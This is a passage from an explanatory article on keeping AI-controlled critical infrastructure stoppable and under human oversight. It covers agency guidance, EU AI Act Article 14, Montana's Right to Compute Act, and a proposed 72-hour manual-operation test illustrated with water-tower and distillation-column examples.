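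The agencies are cautious about giving AI direct control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They recommend limiting such control when no person is involved in the decision. They say that large language models, the kind behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. They also warn that staff may lose the manual skills they need when the AI fails. They suggest training staff to check the AI's output against other sensors or their own senses.

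This covers the default action and much of the independent protection. But the guidance is voluntary, sets no minimum coping time, and relies on trained staff to return the process to manual control.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will legally require high-risk AI systems to have human oversight, including, where appropriate, a stop button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. AI that serves as a safety component in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity counts as high-risk. AI that only optimizes a process, with a separate protection system beneath it, may fall outside that definition. The Act also requires organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, so it does not provide for a stop button that anyone could use.

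The EU has postponed these duties. The National Law Review reported that an amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws.

As introduced, Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 would have required anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to disable it and return to human control within a reasonable time. The enacted version instead requires a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognized standard, and a plan prepared under federal requirements is enough to comply. A careful company's policy might include a way to disable the AI, but the law doesn't require one.

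The Chinese draft on driverless cars is narrower than any of these, but more specific about the default action. If a car loses its connection or remote help, the draft requires the car to deal with the failure locally. Regulators could write similar rules for pumps or power stations, and test whether the equipment meets them.

### Can a safe stop replace the people who run the service?

Infrastructure that anyone can stop is most feasible when designers plan for it early. At the JSR plant, the interlocks and emergency shutdown existed before the AI, so the engineers only had to keep the AI from interfering with them. Choosing a larger tank or a spring-loaded valve before a plant is built is also much easier than replacing equipment in a working one. If the process can stay idle, as a distillation column can, an untrained person can then trigger a shutdown and leave the rest to the equipment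 until qualified staff arrive.

The opposing view is that a safe stop only delays the problem unless people can run the service themselves. One proposal would therefore require high-hazard industries to prove that they can operate for 72 hours without AI. Each plant would define in advance which events take control away from the AI, and its operators could act on them without consulting a distant AI team. The plant would measure how long staff take to stabilize the process by hand, how many errors they make and what share of them have practised. When the AI came back, it would only give advice at first, while people kept running the plant.

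The proposal concerns whether people can keep a service going for 72 hours without AI, which is as long as the AP1000 reactor can cool itself without people.

Storage alone could rarely meet such a requirement. The town in the water-tower example uses 500 cubic metres an hour, so 72 hours of water plus the fire reserve would take 37,000 cubic metres, more than nine times the six-hour minimum. But a simple float switch, which starts the pump when the level is low and stops it when the tank is full, could keep the water flowing for months without skilled people, though at a higher electricity cost. The opposing view is therefore too strong for services that conventional automation can run.

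It is much more convincing for the distillation column. ENEOS chose a task that conventional controls could not handle, because it saw no reason to replace controls that worked. If other companies follow this sensible policy, AI will tend to take over jobs for which the only fallback is a skilled person. As Bainbridge warned, that skill will fade unless people practise it.

Practicing manual control may cost less than managers expect. ENEOS reports that the AI uses about 40% less steam than manual control. Running the column by hand for three days would use as much steam as five days under the AI, so one such exercise a year would add about 0.5% to annual steam use. Staff time and any substandard product would add to the cost. The exercise also carries some risk, so the safety system has to stay in service throughout.

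A company could pass a 72-hour test and still be unprepared for a longer interruption. Three days is nine eight-hour shifts, which existing staff can probably cover with overtime. Baidu's cars were off the roads in Wuhan for about four months, or roughly 360 shifts. For an outage that long, an operator would need extra trained people or a simpler way of running the service that it could keep up indefinitely.
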